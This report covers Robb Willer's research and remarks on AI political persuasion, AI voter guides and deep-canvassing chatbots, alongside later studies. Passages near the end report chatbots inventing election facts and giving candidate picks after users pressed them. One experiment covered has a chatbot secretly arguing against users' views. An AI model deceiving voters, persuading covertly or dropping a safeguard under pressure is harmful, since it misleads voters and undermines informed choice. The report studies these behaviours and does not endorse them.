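# Robb Willer on AI persuasion, elections and democratic discourse

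## Who Robb Willer is and what he has said about AI in politics

Robb Willer is an American sociologist and social psychologist at Stanford University who studies how people form political opinions and what changes them. In late 2022 his research group ran three experiments to test whether a short argument written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could change a reader's view of a public policy. The arguments moved readers' views by a few points on a scale from 0 to 100. Willer has since spoken in public about how such persuasion might affect elections and political debate.

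Willer is primarily a professor of sociology. His university profile, Stanford University's *Robb Willer*, also lists courtesy appointments in psychology and organizational behavior and the co-directorship of the Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society. He is a faculty affiliate of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), according to Stanford HAI's *Robb Willer*. He also directs two labs. The Politics and Social Change Lab, which was still called the Polarization and Social Change Lab in early 2023, studies democracy and political change. Polarization is the growing distance between political camps, either in their policy views or in their feelings about each other. The AI for Public Benefit Lab, according to Willer's website, "tests how AI can be used to benefit people and civic life" and also studies the risks.

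Willer made his name studying persuasion between people and turned to AI only later. He is known above all for work on "moral reframing", arguing for a position in terms of the audience's moral values rather than the speaker's. In 2021 he co-led the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a very large experiment that compared 25 ways of reducing anti-democratic attitudes. His AI projects now extend well beyond persuasion. They include an AI voter guide, a study of labels that identify messages as AI-generated, and a planned "social science simulator", a model that would be trained on tens of thousands of past survey responses to forecast how people will answer in a new study.

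### The experiments behind his comments

Willer's statements about AI in politics rest mostly on one study, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, published in *Nature Communications*. The first author, Hui Bai, was a postdoctoral researcher in Willer's lab. Willer is the last author, and the other co-authors are Jan Voelkel, Shane Muldowney and Johannes Eichstaedt. The paper circulated as a preprint in early 2023, more than two years before the journal published it on July 1, 2025.

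The study consists of three preregistered experiments, meaning that the team publicly recorded its research questions and planned analysis before collecting the data. The experiments included a total of 4,829 American adults and took place in November and December 2022. Each participant rated their support for a policy, read one short text, and rated the policy again. These texts were static messages, which readers could not reply to. The study did not test conversational persuasion, where a chatbot argues with someone over several turns.

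In the first two experiments, participants were randomly assigned to read one of four kinds of text: an argument for the policy written by an LLM, one written by a layperson, an LLM argument that another participant had picked out of five as the most likely to persuade, or, for the control group, a text on an irrelevant topic such as the history of skiing. The third experiment left out the layperson-written and human-picked arguments.

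The comparison was reasonably fair, at least between a model and an ordinary person. Both got the same short instruction, which in the first experiment asked for about 200 words in favor of a total smoking ban in public places. The human writers came from Prolific, a website for paid studies. They had to support the policy themselves, at 60 or more on the scale, and the most persuasive writer stood to win $100. Each side supplied 50 texts per experiment, so the result did not depend on one unusually persuasive text.

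The table gives each group's attitude change, which is its change in support minus the control group's, in points on the 0 to 100 scale. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Policy | Model | Participants | LLM text | LLM text picked by a person | Layperson's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public smoking ban | GPT-3 | 1,203 | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) |
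| 2 | Assault weapons ban | GPT-3.5 | 2,016 | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) |
| 3 | Carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration | GPT-3.5 | 1,610 | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) | not tested | not tested |

Suppose two people both put their support for the smoking ban at 50, and then one reads a GPT-3 argument for the ban while the other reads about skiing. If the skiing reader stays at 50, the first experiment's estimate puts the other at 53.62, with a confidence interval of about 52 to 55. The 3.62-point difference is an average, so it could come from nearly everyone moving up slightly or from a few people moving up a lot. It does not mean that 3.62 percent of readers switched sides. The experiments measured support only straight after the reading, so they don't show how long the shift lasts.

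Bai and colleagues found no reliable difference between the LLM texts and the laypeople's texts. The LLM texts were 0.26 points ahead on smoking and 0.52 points behind on assault weapons, both well within the margin of error. Because too little data can also produce such a result, the team calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. In both experiments, these favored "no difference" over "some difference" by more than 20 to 1. Having a person pick the best of five LLM texts may have helped a little. Across the two experiments combined, the picked texts had a 0.94-point advantage over unpicked ones, just short of statistical significance.

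The human benchmark is low, though, because these writers were not political consultants or campaign staff. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that experts might still beat the models. The comparison also covers only two of the six policies, because the third experiment had no human-written arguments.

In the first two experiments combined, the effect of the LLM texts was about 5 points larger for strong Democrats than for strong Republicans, the two ends of a seven-point party scale. For human texts, the difference was about 4 points. The LLM texts also worked better on people who already supported the policy. Each extra point of initial support added about 0.05 points to the effect, so someone who started at 80 would move about 3 points further than someone who started at 20. The human texts showed no such pattern. These analyses are exploratory. Every argument in the study also favored the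 policy (nobody read an LLM text against gun control or a carbon tax, for example), so it is hard to tell whether LLM arguments in general strengthen existing views or whether these particular arguments happened to suit supporters.

Differences in the samples' party makeup may also partly explain why the second experiment produced the smallest average effect. It had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, while Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one in the first and third. But the second experiment's topic, gun control, is divisive, and that may be the whole explanation.

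### How readers saw the two kinds of author

Participants were not told who had written the texts. When asked to guess in the second experiment, 94.4% of those who had read an LLM text chose some kind of human author, as did 94.7% of those who had read a layperson's text. This was in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, and readers today may well be more suspicious.

Participants did notice a difference in style. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated LLM authors about 9 points lower than human authors for vivid storytelling and 7 points lower for anger, but between 3 and 4 points higher for being well informed and for being logical. They also rated LLM authors as slightly less unique, though that difference is doubtful after correcting for the number of traits tested. Ratings for warmth, morality, authenticity and creativity were about the same.

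The texts match these impressions. The laypeople sometimes wrote "I" and "my" when drawing on their own lives, while the models almost never did. The models used "we" more often, along with longer words and a more analytical style. Bai and colleagues then examined whether such impressions helped explain who changed their mind. Their analysis suggests that LLM texts persuaded partly by seeming factual, logical and calm, and human texts partly by seeming original. The team urges caution because this type of statistical analysis is poor at establishing causes.

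GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old. In November 2023, Bai and colleagues checked whether their results were out of date by giving GPT-4 the smoking prompt and comparing its texts with the earlier ones. The language was very similar, and they concluded that the effects they had found would probably hold for newer models. But they did not show the GPT-4 texts to new readers, so they did not measure whether the newer model persuades better. The figures in the table are best read as what a plain request to a 2022 model could achieve.

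### What Willer has said, and when

Willer's first dated remarks on the subject appeared on February 27, 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, in *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023), a Stanford HAI news article about the preprint. He said AI had become sophisticated enough that it "raises some high-stakes questions for policy- and lawmakers that demand their attention". He added that the technology could affect political debate and that "we should get out in front of these issues from the start".

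The article includes nothing else from him. The sharper call for "immediate consideration of regulations" on political uses of AI comes from Bai, as does the list of possible abuses, from mass-produced online comments to letters to the editor. The article also states that the AI texts were at least as persuasive as human ones "across all topics", which goes beyond the published study because it included only two head-to-head comparisons.

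The second, longer set of remarks dates from November 6, 2025, four months after the journal published the paper. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford's business school, Walsh (2025) interviewed Willer about the finished study. Willer summed up the main result this way: "Messages developed by AI are about as persuasive as those developed by people." He added a condition, "though readers did not know the source of the message", and said the pattern held "quite consistently, across a range of policy issues". That description is right for the finding that LLM texts persuade, which covers six policies, but generous for the claim that they match human texts, which was tested only on the smoking ban and the assault weapons ban.

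He also told Walsh that "people had different perceptions of these persuasive appeals". According to Walsh, participants attributed the persuasiveness of the human texts to narrative and personal experience, and that of the LLM texts to logic and facts. But participants only rated the authors, and the link to persuasion comes from the team's own tentative analysis.

Willer said that shifts this small would not "destabilize society", but he worried that large amounts of AI-written content could deepen division before the 2026 midterm elections, then a year away. The warning about the midterms is Walsh's paraphrase rather than Willer's own words.

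Stanford University's news service ran the same article under a different headline, *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*. The quotations are identical, so the two versions count as one statement.

Walsh's article also covers a second study, whose findings could be mistaken for Willer's. Zakary Tormala, a marketing professor at Stanford, and the doctoral candidate Louise Lu conducted it with Adam Duhachek of the University of Illinois Chicago. They showed people arguments against their own position and varied only whether the supposed author was a human or an AI. People were more open to the opposing case when they believed it came from AI. Willer's experiments instead varied the text and kept the author hidden. The article's hopeful remarks about AI helping people listen to the other side come from Tormala and Lu.

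Willer's dated public remarks on AI in politics appear to consist of two sets, made more than two and a half years apart and both published by Stanford. The publications page of the AI for Public Benefit Lab lists only one item of media coverage for the persuasion study, the same Stanford news article, along with a press release and a social media thread. Willer gives plenty of interviews, but many of them concern polarization. In *Saving Democracy with Robb Willer*, an episode of the podcast *Opinion Science*, Luttrell talked with him about how people can persuade others across party lines and how to reduce political animosity. The paper discusses risks and possible regulation more fully than either article, but it has five authors and no part of the text is attributed to Willer alone.

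## The warning about mass-produced political messages

In November 2025, Willer warned more about the quantity of AI-written political messages than about the power of any one of them. He reasoned roughly that AI messages persuade about as well as messages from people, and that anyone can now produce them in huge numbers. In his account, each message shifts opinion only a little, but the messages work best on people who already agree, so mass-producing them could push the two sides further apart. Willer never set this out as a formal argument, and Walsh paraphrased parts of it, so the steps are a reconstruction. Later evidence supports some steps much better than others.

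### Can AI out-argue people?

Bai and colleagues found that the models of 2022 were about as persuasive as laypeople. Newer models do much better in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations, three of them on political attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

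The human persuaders were far stronger than those in Willer's study. They included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament that had started with 1,154 people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The group also included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

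| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are measured against the control group, and the last row comes from a separate experiment with its own AI comparison. The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. It raised their effect by about one point, which could easily be chance.

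The more telling result for Willer's warning came when the researchers limited the AI's length and speed. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. At roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6), and its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37. So the AI seems to win mainly by supplying more material. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were poor at noticing when their partner made things up.

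A short social media post has no room for 37 claims, so "about as persuasive" may still be a fair description of the static messages Willer's team tested, even though it now understates what AI can do in conversation. Using a bigger model doesn't seem to make such messages much more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* tested messages of 150 to 250 words from 24 models on 25,982 American adults.

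Static messages also seem to be less persuasive than conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study from Hackenburg's group, compared conversations with 200-word texts. The conversations were 41% to 52% more effective, as Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. If a conversation moved someone 10 points, a text would move them about 7. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

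### Cheap to write, costly to deliver

Willer's point about scale is the hardest to dispute. In the interview, which Stanford University also published, he said "it would not be technically difficult to massively scale up AI-generated content". A year later, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that midterm campaigns were using AI agents that could hold thousands of text conversations in a day.

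But writing a message is only part of the cost of persuading someone. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which is probably why the saving is only a quarter to a half even though the text costs almost nothing. Traditional methods are also easier to scale up for now.

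These figures come from conversations rather than posts. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, some participants in the experiment watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for a pro-immigration policy, while others discussed immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cost of persuading someone with a flood of posts could be quite different, because people who run fake accounts don't have to buy advertising but can't be sure anyone will see their posts.

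Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. This suggests that Willer was right to worry about the volume of messages rather than about unusually clever ones, but volume only helps if it brings in readers.

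### Small shifts and hardened views

Willer conceded that shifts of a few points would not "destabilize society", and later research gives further reasons to think so. One is that the effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

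Changing someone's opinion also doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be unrelated. AI can affect behavior. In the fourth of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it got people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did. But about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

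Mass-produced messages would reach people many times, though. Nobody knows whether the small effects would then add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

Willer worries that mass use of AI-written political messages could widen political divides, because the AI texts in his study had the largest effect on people who already supported the policy. But this finding was exploratory, and the effect is small. If two people who start 60 points apart both read an LLM text, the gap grows to only about 63 points.

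Other experiments mostly found the opposite. In late summer 2024, David Rand's team had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a chatbot on the participant's own side had little effect, but Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward him. In the preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's existing views. They lowered people's confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that they could raise it.

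Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, people who initially disagreed with the AI changed their views more than other participants did in two of the three versions tested.

The difference may arise because all of these studies used conversations. An opponent can simply dismiss a fixed text, but a chatbot can respond to their particular objection. People who already agree also have less room to move up the scale. Reinforcement is the weakest step in Willer's reasoning, because it seems to occur only with some messages in some settings, and perhaps only with the particular arguments in his study.

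Bai and colleagues measured support for policies, not how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other. A campaign could still increase polarization by making each side despise the other, without changing anyone's mind about a carbon tax. That is closer to what Willer feared for the midterms, but his experiments did not test it.

### The 2026 midterms

According to Walsh, Willer thought foreign or domestic actors might use artificial agents to flood social media during the 2026 midterms with campaigns designed to drive Americans further apart. Willer said "the mind boggles" at the ways people could use the technology to "threaten our already-frazzled democracy". He was describing a possibility, so an election without such a flood would not prove him wrong.

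Early evidence suggests that AI persuasion achieved little. Tadepalli (2026) reviewed it two weeks after the vote in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and admitted that the ads had not been very effective. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand people contacted. Tadepalli argues that if AI ads had won over many people late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

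The reply rates are good evidence that attention is scarce. The argument from the polls is much weaker, because a party can lose for many reasons and might have lost by more without the ads. The argument also has little to do with Willer's scenario. An AI-generated ad is an ordinary ad made with new tools, whereas a campaign that aims to increase hostility need not favor either party, so it could succeed without affecting the gap between the polls and the result.

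Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but that is only his impression.

Foreign operations have a mixed record. OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, covered five, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

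The campaigns that OpenAI described on October 8, 2026, less than a month before the midterms, got somewhat further, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. But their AI-written social media comments, which most resemble the flood Willer had in mind, seem to have attracted little attention.

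### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The strongest counter-evidence comes from a field experiment published on November 26, 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third also had an ordinary chatbot, then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

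Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). The one overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot outside a study cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

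The same objection applies to Willer's experiments, whose participants had agreed to read whatever text came up, unlike people scrolling through a feed. In that respect, Kalla's result supports the view that attention, rather than the quality of the argument, limits how much political messages persuade people.

However, the experiment did not test a flood of posts. Kalla's chatbot had to wait until the user raised the subject, whereas posts appear in a feed whether or not the user asks for them. Hundreds of accounts repeating the same opinion might also make it look more popular than it is, which a private chatbot can't do. The experiment could not test whether AI messages harden views people already hold or make them angrier at the other party, because the stealth chatbot always argued against the user's existing view.

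### Microtargeting

Text that costs little to produce also makes it easier to send different messages to different people, which is called microtargeting. Willer's work on moral reframing, or arguing from the audience's values, naturally raises the question of microtargeting. Someone who wants liberals to support higher military spending, for example, might argue that the armed forces give poor recruits a fair chance, rather than appeal to patriotism. This only requires knowing roughly which political camp the audience belongs to. Microtargeting can go down to the individual, and an LLM could write a separate version for every voter.

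Early results suggested that personalizing messages with AI would make them more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages had more influence than non-personalized ones. A study from before the current models found a more limited benefit. According to MIT Sloan's *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, targeting helped when a campaign had a single issue to push, but very fine tailoring may add little.

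More recent work on political issues offers less support for microtargeting. Argyle and colleagues found that customized AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covered more than 42,000 British participants and 19 models, also found that personalization made little difference, as Simon reports, but that including more facts made models more persuasive. That would make sense if the same facts persuade most people, because personalization could then add little to a generic message full of them. But the models in that study adapted to people's attitudes and demographics rather than their moral values, so the result does not count directly against moral reframing.

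Willer's recorded concern is the volume of political messages AI could produce, and the flood he described would not require tailoring messages to anyone. He does not appear to have commented publicly on AI microtargeting.

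## Using AI to inform voters and reduce hostility

Willer's lab also studies whether AI can help people understand their ballots and whether it can reduce partisan animosity, or dislike of the other party's supporters. Reducing animosity is a different aim from changing people's opinions on policy, but one of the lab's experiments did try to change opinions on immigration in a direction the researchers had chosen.

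### The Strengthening Democracy Challenge

Willer's approach grew out of the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which had little to do with AI. In the podcast episode *How to reduce partisan animosity*, he told Grossmann (2023) that his team had a good idea or two for reducing partisan hostility but decided to ask the whole field for its best ones. The team received 252 proposals from 419 people in 17 countries. With help from 29 experts, it picked 25 that would each fit into eight minutes of an online survey and tested them on 32,059 Americans in spring 2022.

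*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu et al., 2024) reported the results, with Willer as last author. All three outcomes in the table use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average in the control group | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 |
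| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 |

The most effective treatment for animosity used a British beer advertisement in which pairs of strangers with opposing views build a bar together and then discuss their disagreements over a drink. Appeals to a shared identity, such as being American, also worked well. Different treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and the most effective was correcting people's exaggerated ideas of what the other side believes. Reducing hostility therefore doesn't necessarily make people more committed to democratic rules, although the treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates.

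Only one of the 25 treatments was a chatbot. It corrected misperceptions about policy views and ranked somewhat below the middle in reducing animosity.

Willer told Grossmann that surveys are not the same as "real world field interventions", and he expected many of the effects to fade outside the survey. He thought the most effective remedy would be to "fundamentally change the structure of people's information environments", so that people regularly saw accurate information about the other side. He was talking about information in general, but a chatbot that answers voters' questions from a neutral source would be a small step in that direction.

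### A voter guide built on Ballotpedia

American ballots are often long, and the people who know least about politics are the least likely to use a voter guide. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites this as the reason Willer's team built a chatbot for the 2024 election. The chatbot was "grounded" in data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American elections. A grounded system looks up relevant entries in a chosen source and has the model answer from them rather than from its training data. If a voter asks where two candidates stand on rent control, the model receives both candidates' entries along with the question. If neither entry mentions rent control, a well-built system says so instead of guessing.

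The team tested the guide in a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. One group used the guide, and the other used whatever source of election information they preferred. People who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and less partisan animosity than the other group, and they chose candidates who better matched their own policy views.

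Stanford Impact Labs and a news item about the working paper *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) give the direction of these effects, including the drop in animosity, but not their size. According to the news item, a national survey found that a significant share of Americans are open to using AI for voter information, though many worry about accuracy and bias.

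The comparison group makes the experiment realistic, because in an election the alternative to an AI guide is whatever people already read. But it also makes the drop in animosity hard to interpret. Some people in the comparison group may have gone to partisan websites, which could have made them more hostile. The guide's users might then have been less hostile by comparison only because the guide didn't provoke them. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of Ballotpedia's information, which people could have read without any AI.

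The team is now working with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose AI assistant answers questions about a voter's own ballot. The assistant draws on Ballotpedia, Congress.gov, and ballot and election data from Democracy Works. The researchers plan to test whether it gives voters the knowledge they need and how it compares with other tools. In a separate audit, they will compare VoteMate with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions each will answer. The project has eight named members, and its published description doesn't attribute any of these claims or plans to Willer personally.

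### Better answers, but no clear effect on turnout

A similar experiment gives less reason to expect higher turnout. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 Californians shortly before the November 2024 election and assigned each of them one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could question a chatbot that drew only on the state's official voter guide, and the others got the guide as a web page. Since both groups had the same information, any difference between them came from the format.

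The chatbot helped with harder questions, whose answers were deeper in the guide. Its users were 18% more accurate on these and took 10% less time, though they did no better on basic questions. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. But a week later, when everyone took a similar quiz without either tool, the two groups scored the same. Ash and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on whether people said they had voted, and no clear effect on how they voted.

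This doesn't contradict the result from Willer's team, which measured the intention to vote rather than voting. It also concerned ballot measures rather than candidates. People often intend to vote and then don't, so the BallotBot result is a good reason not to assume that a stronger intention to vote means higher turnout.

Forgetting may matter less if voters have the chatbot open while they fill in a mail ballot, because they don't need to remember anything for a week. VoteMate is meant to be used this way.

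Other studies suggest that chatbots can inform people, but don't show that a special voter guide is necessary. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, found that people learn about as much from ordinary conversational AI as from searching for themselves. In *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), a chatbot grounded in party information increased people's knowledge of what the parties stood for without changing how they rated the parties.

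### General chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Most people who ask AI about an election will probably use a general chatbot rather than a research team's guide. In October 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of these, 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote (Lee, 2026, *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, a Korean article on the survey). That is about 3% of all adults.

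The answers they got were often poor. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), in *The Washington Post*, examined more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time and, when they did name one, got it wrong 22% of the time. These figures imply that only about four in ten guides gave the right district.

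Another study tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. McQue (2026) covered it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the results. In October, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the study used the model through a programming interface, where some safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit behind the study replied that its own comparison had found similar answers on the web version.

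Lee reports that the rate of factual errors fell to zero for both ChatGPT and Google's AI in a 2026 test by the States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit. But ChatGPT left out the list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about candidates for governor. The center also says the two platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

These failures partly support the approach of Willer's team, which built its guide because general chatbots can invent facts or miss local details. But Schaul and Duncan also point out that partnerships to supply OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots with trusted election information did not prevent significant errors. Access to good data evidently isn't enough if the model doesn't use it properly. High user ratings don't prove that a guide is accurate either, because a voter who needs one will have trouble noticing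 its mistakes.

Chatbots also give voting advice, sometimes after refusing. In a small test, NPR asked five of them about races in New York, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five first declined to recommend anyone. After two or three prompts, often with the claim that the user was "in a hurry", four of them gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI objected that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way.

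Some advice follows from what the voter wants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate.

### How the choice of sources shaped voting advice in Japan

An experiment during Japan's February 2026 election shows how much AI voting advice can depend on the sources a model retrieves. According to Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki created 36,300 fictional voter profiles with different views on 12 policy issues. They asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search turned on, which party each voter should support.

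When the profiles contained left-leaning views, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held broadly similar positions. When the profiles contained no policy views, three of the five models often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, so this wasn't a general bias to the left.

Hall and Miyazaki traced the pattern to the models' sources. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper on an open website, but Japan's major news outlets block AI systems from reading their sites. The models therefore drew heavily on the party's material and treated it as ordinary journalism.

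The result supports the decision to base a voter guide on a nonpartisan source. It also means whoever selects and maintains the source has a lot of influence. If Ballotpedia had a detailed entry for one candidate and two lines for the opponent, a chatbot could report both accurately and still give voters a lopsided picture.

### Deep canvassing by chatbot

The lab's immigration experiment was more openly persuasive. Deep canvassing is a long, personal conversation that encourages someone to see an issue from another person's perspective. It can reduce prejudice for a long time, but it takes a lot of work. *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants* (Costello, Pennycook, Willer and Rand) tested whether an LLM could hold these conversations in place of a human canvasser.

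They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an AI about either undocumented immigration or, in the control group, smartphone preferences. Both conversations had the same structure, so merely chatting with a friendly AI can't explain the difference between the groups.

Right after the conversation, prejudice was 0.12 standard deviations lower than in the control group, and support for pro-immigration policies was 0.14 higher. Both effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person in the immigration group ended up less prejudiced than about 55% of the control group, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect.

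Five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. It is less clear whether support for the policies lasted. An earlier version of the abstract, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that both effects persisted at 30% to 40% of their original size, but the current abstract mentions only the effect on prejudice.

Costello and colleagues also found that the best predictor of the largest changes was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's own experience with immigration, the participant acknowledged having none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. In the conversations about policy, by contrast, AI seemed to persuade people by giving them many facts, so facts may work better on policy questions and stories on feelings about a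 group. But the researchers did not assign people to hear a story or not, and people who admit to having no experience of immigration might be easier to persuade.

The experiment did not test partisan animosity. Someone can become more sympathetic to immigrants without liking Republicans any better, and may even like them less. The lab lists the study under *AI and Persuasion*.

### When does informing become persuading?

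One objection is that a tool that changes votes or attitudes is persuasive, whatever its makers call it. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, found that models can persuade people even in informational contexts. The title of the voter guide paper states that the guide "affects voting intentions". Users' trust in the guide would also make any hidden slant more effective, especially if people are more open to opposing views when they think these come from AI.

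The best defense of the voter guide is that voters' own policy views determine which candidate it moves them toward. Suppose it tells two voters which candidate supports rent control. The voter who favors rent control may move toward that candidate, and the one who opposes it may move away. Both voters' preferences would then fit their own views better, which is consistent with the improved match between policy views and candidates that the team reported.

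But someone still has to decide which issues count toward a match. On this measure, a voter who picks a candidate for honesty or experience, despite disagreeing about rent control, would seem to have made a mistake. Hall similarly distinguishes between making sure that models read balanced sources and deciding how an AI should turn a voter's values into advice. Source grounding helps with the first problem by making invented facts less likely and letting people check an answer against the original entry, but it can't settle the second.

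Neutrality checks could detect some problems that grounding misses. Researchers could ask the same questions about candidates from each party and compare the length, tone and content of the answers. They could also use the Japanese design to see which party a chatbot recommends to fictional voters who are equally close to two parties.

The deep-canvassing chatbot is designed to move people in one direction, so no such check could make it neutral. Its defenders have to argue that reducing prejudice toward immigrants is good, and that users should know the conversation's purpose. A campaign with the opposite goal could try the same technique.

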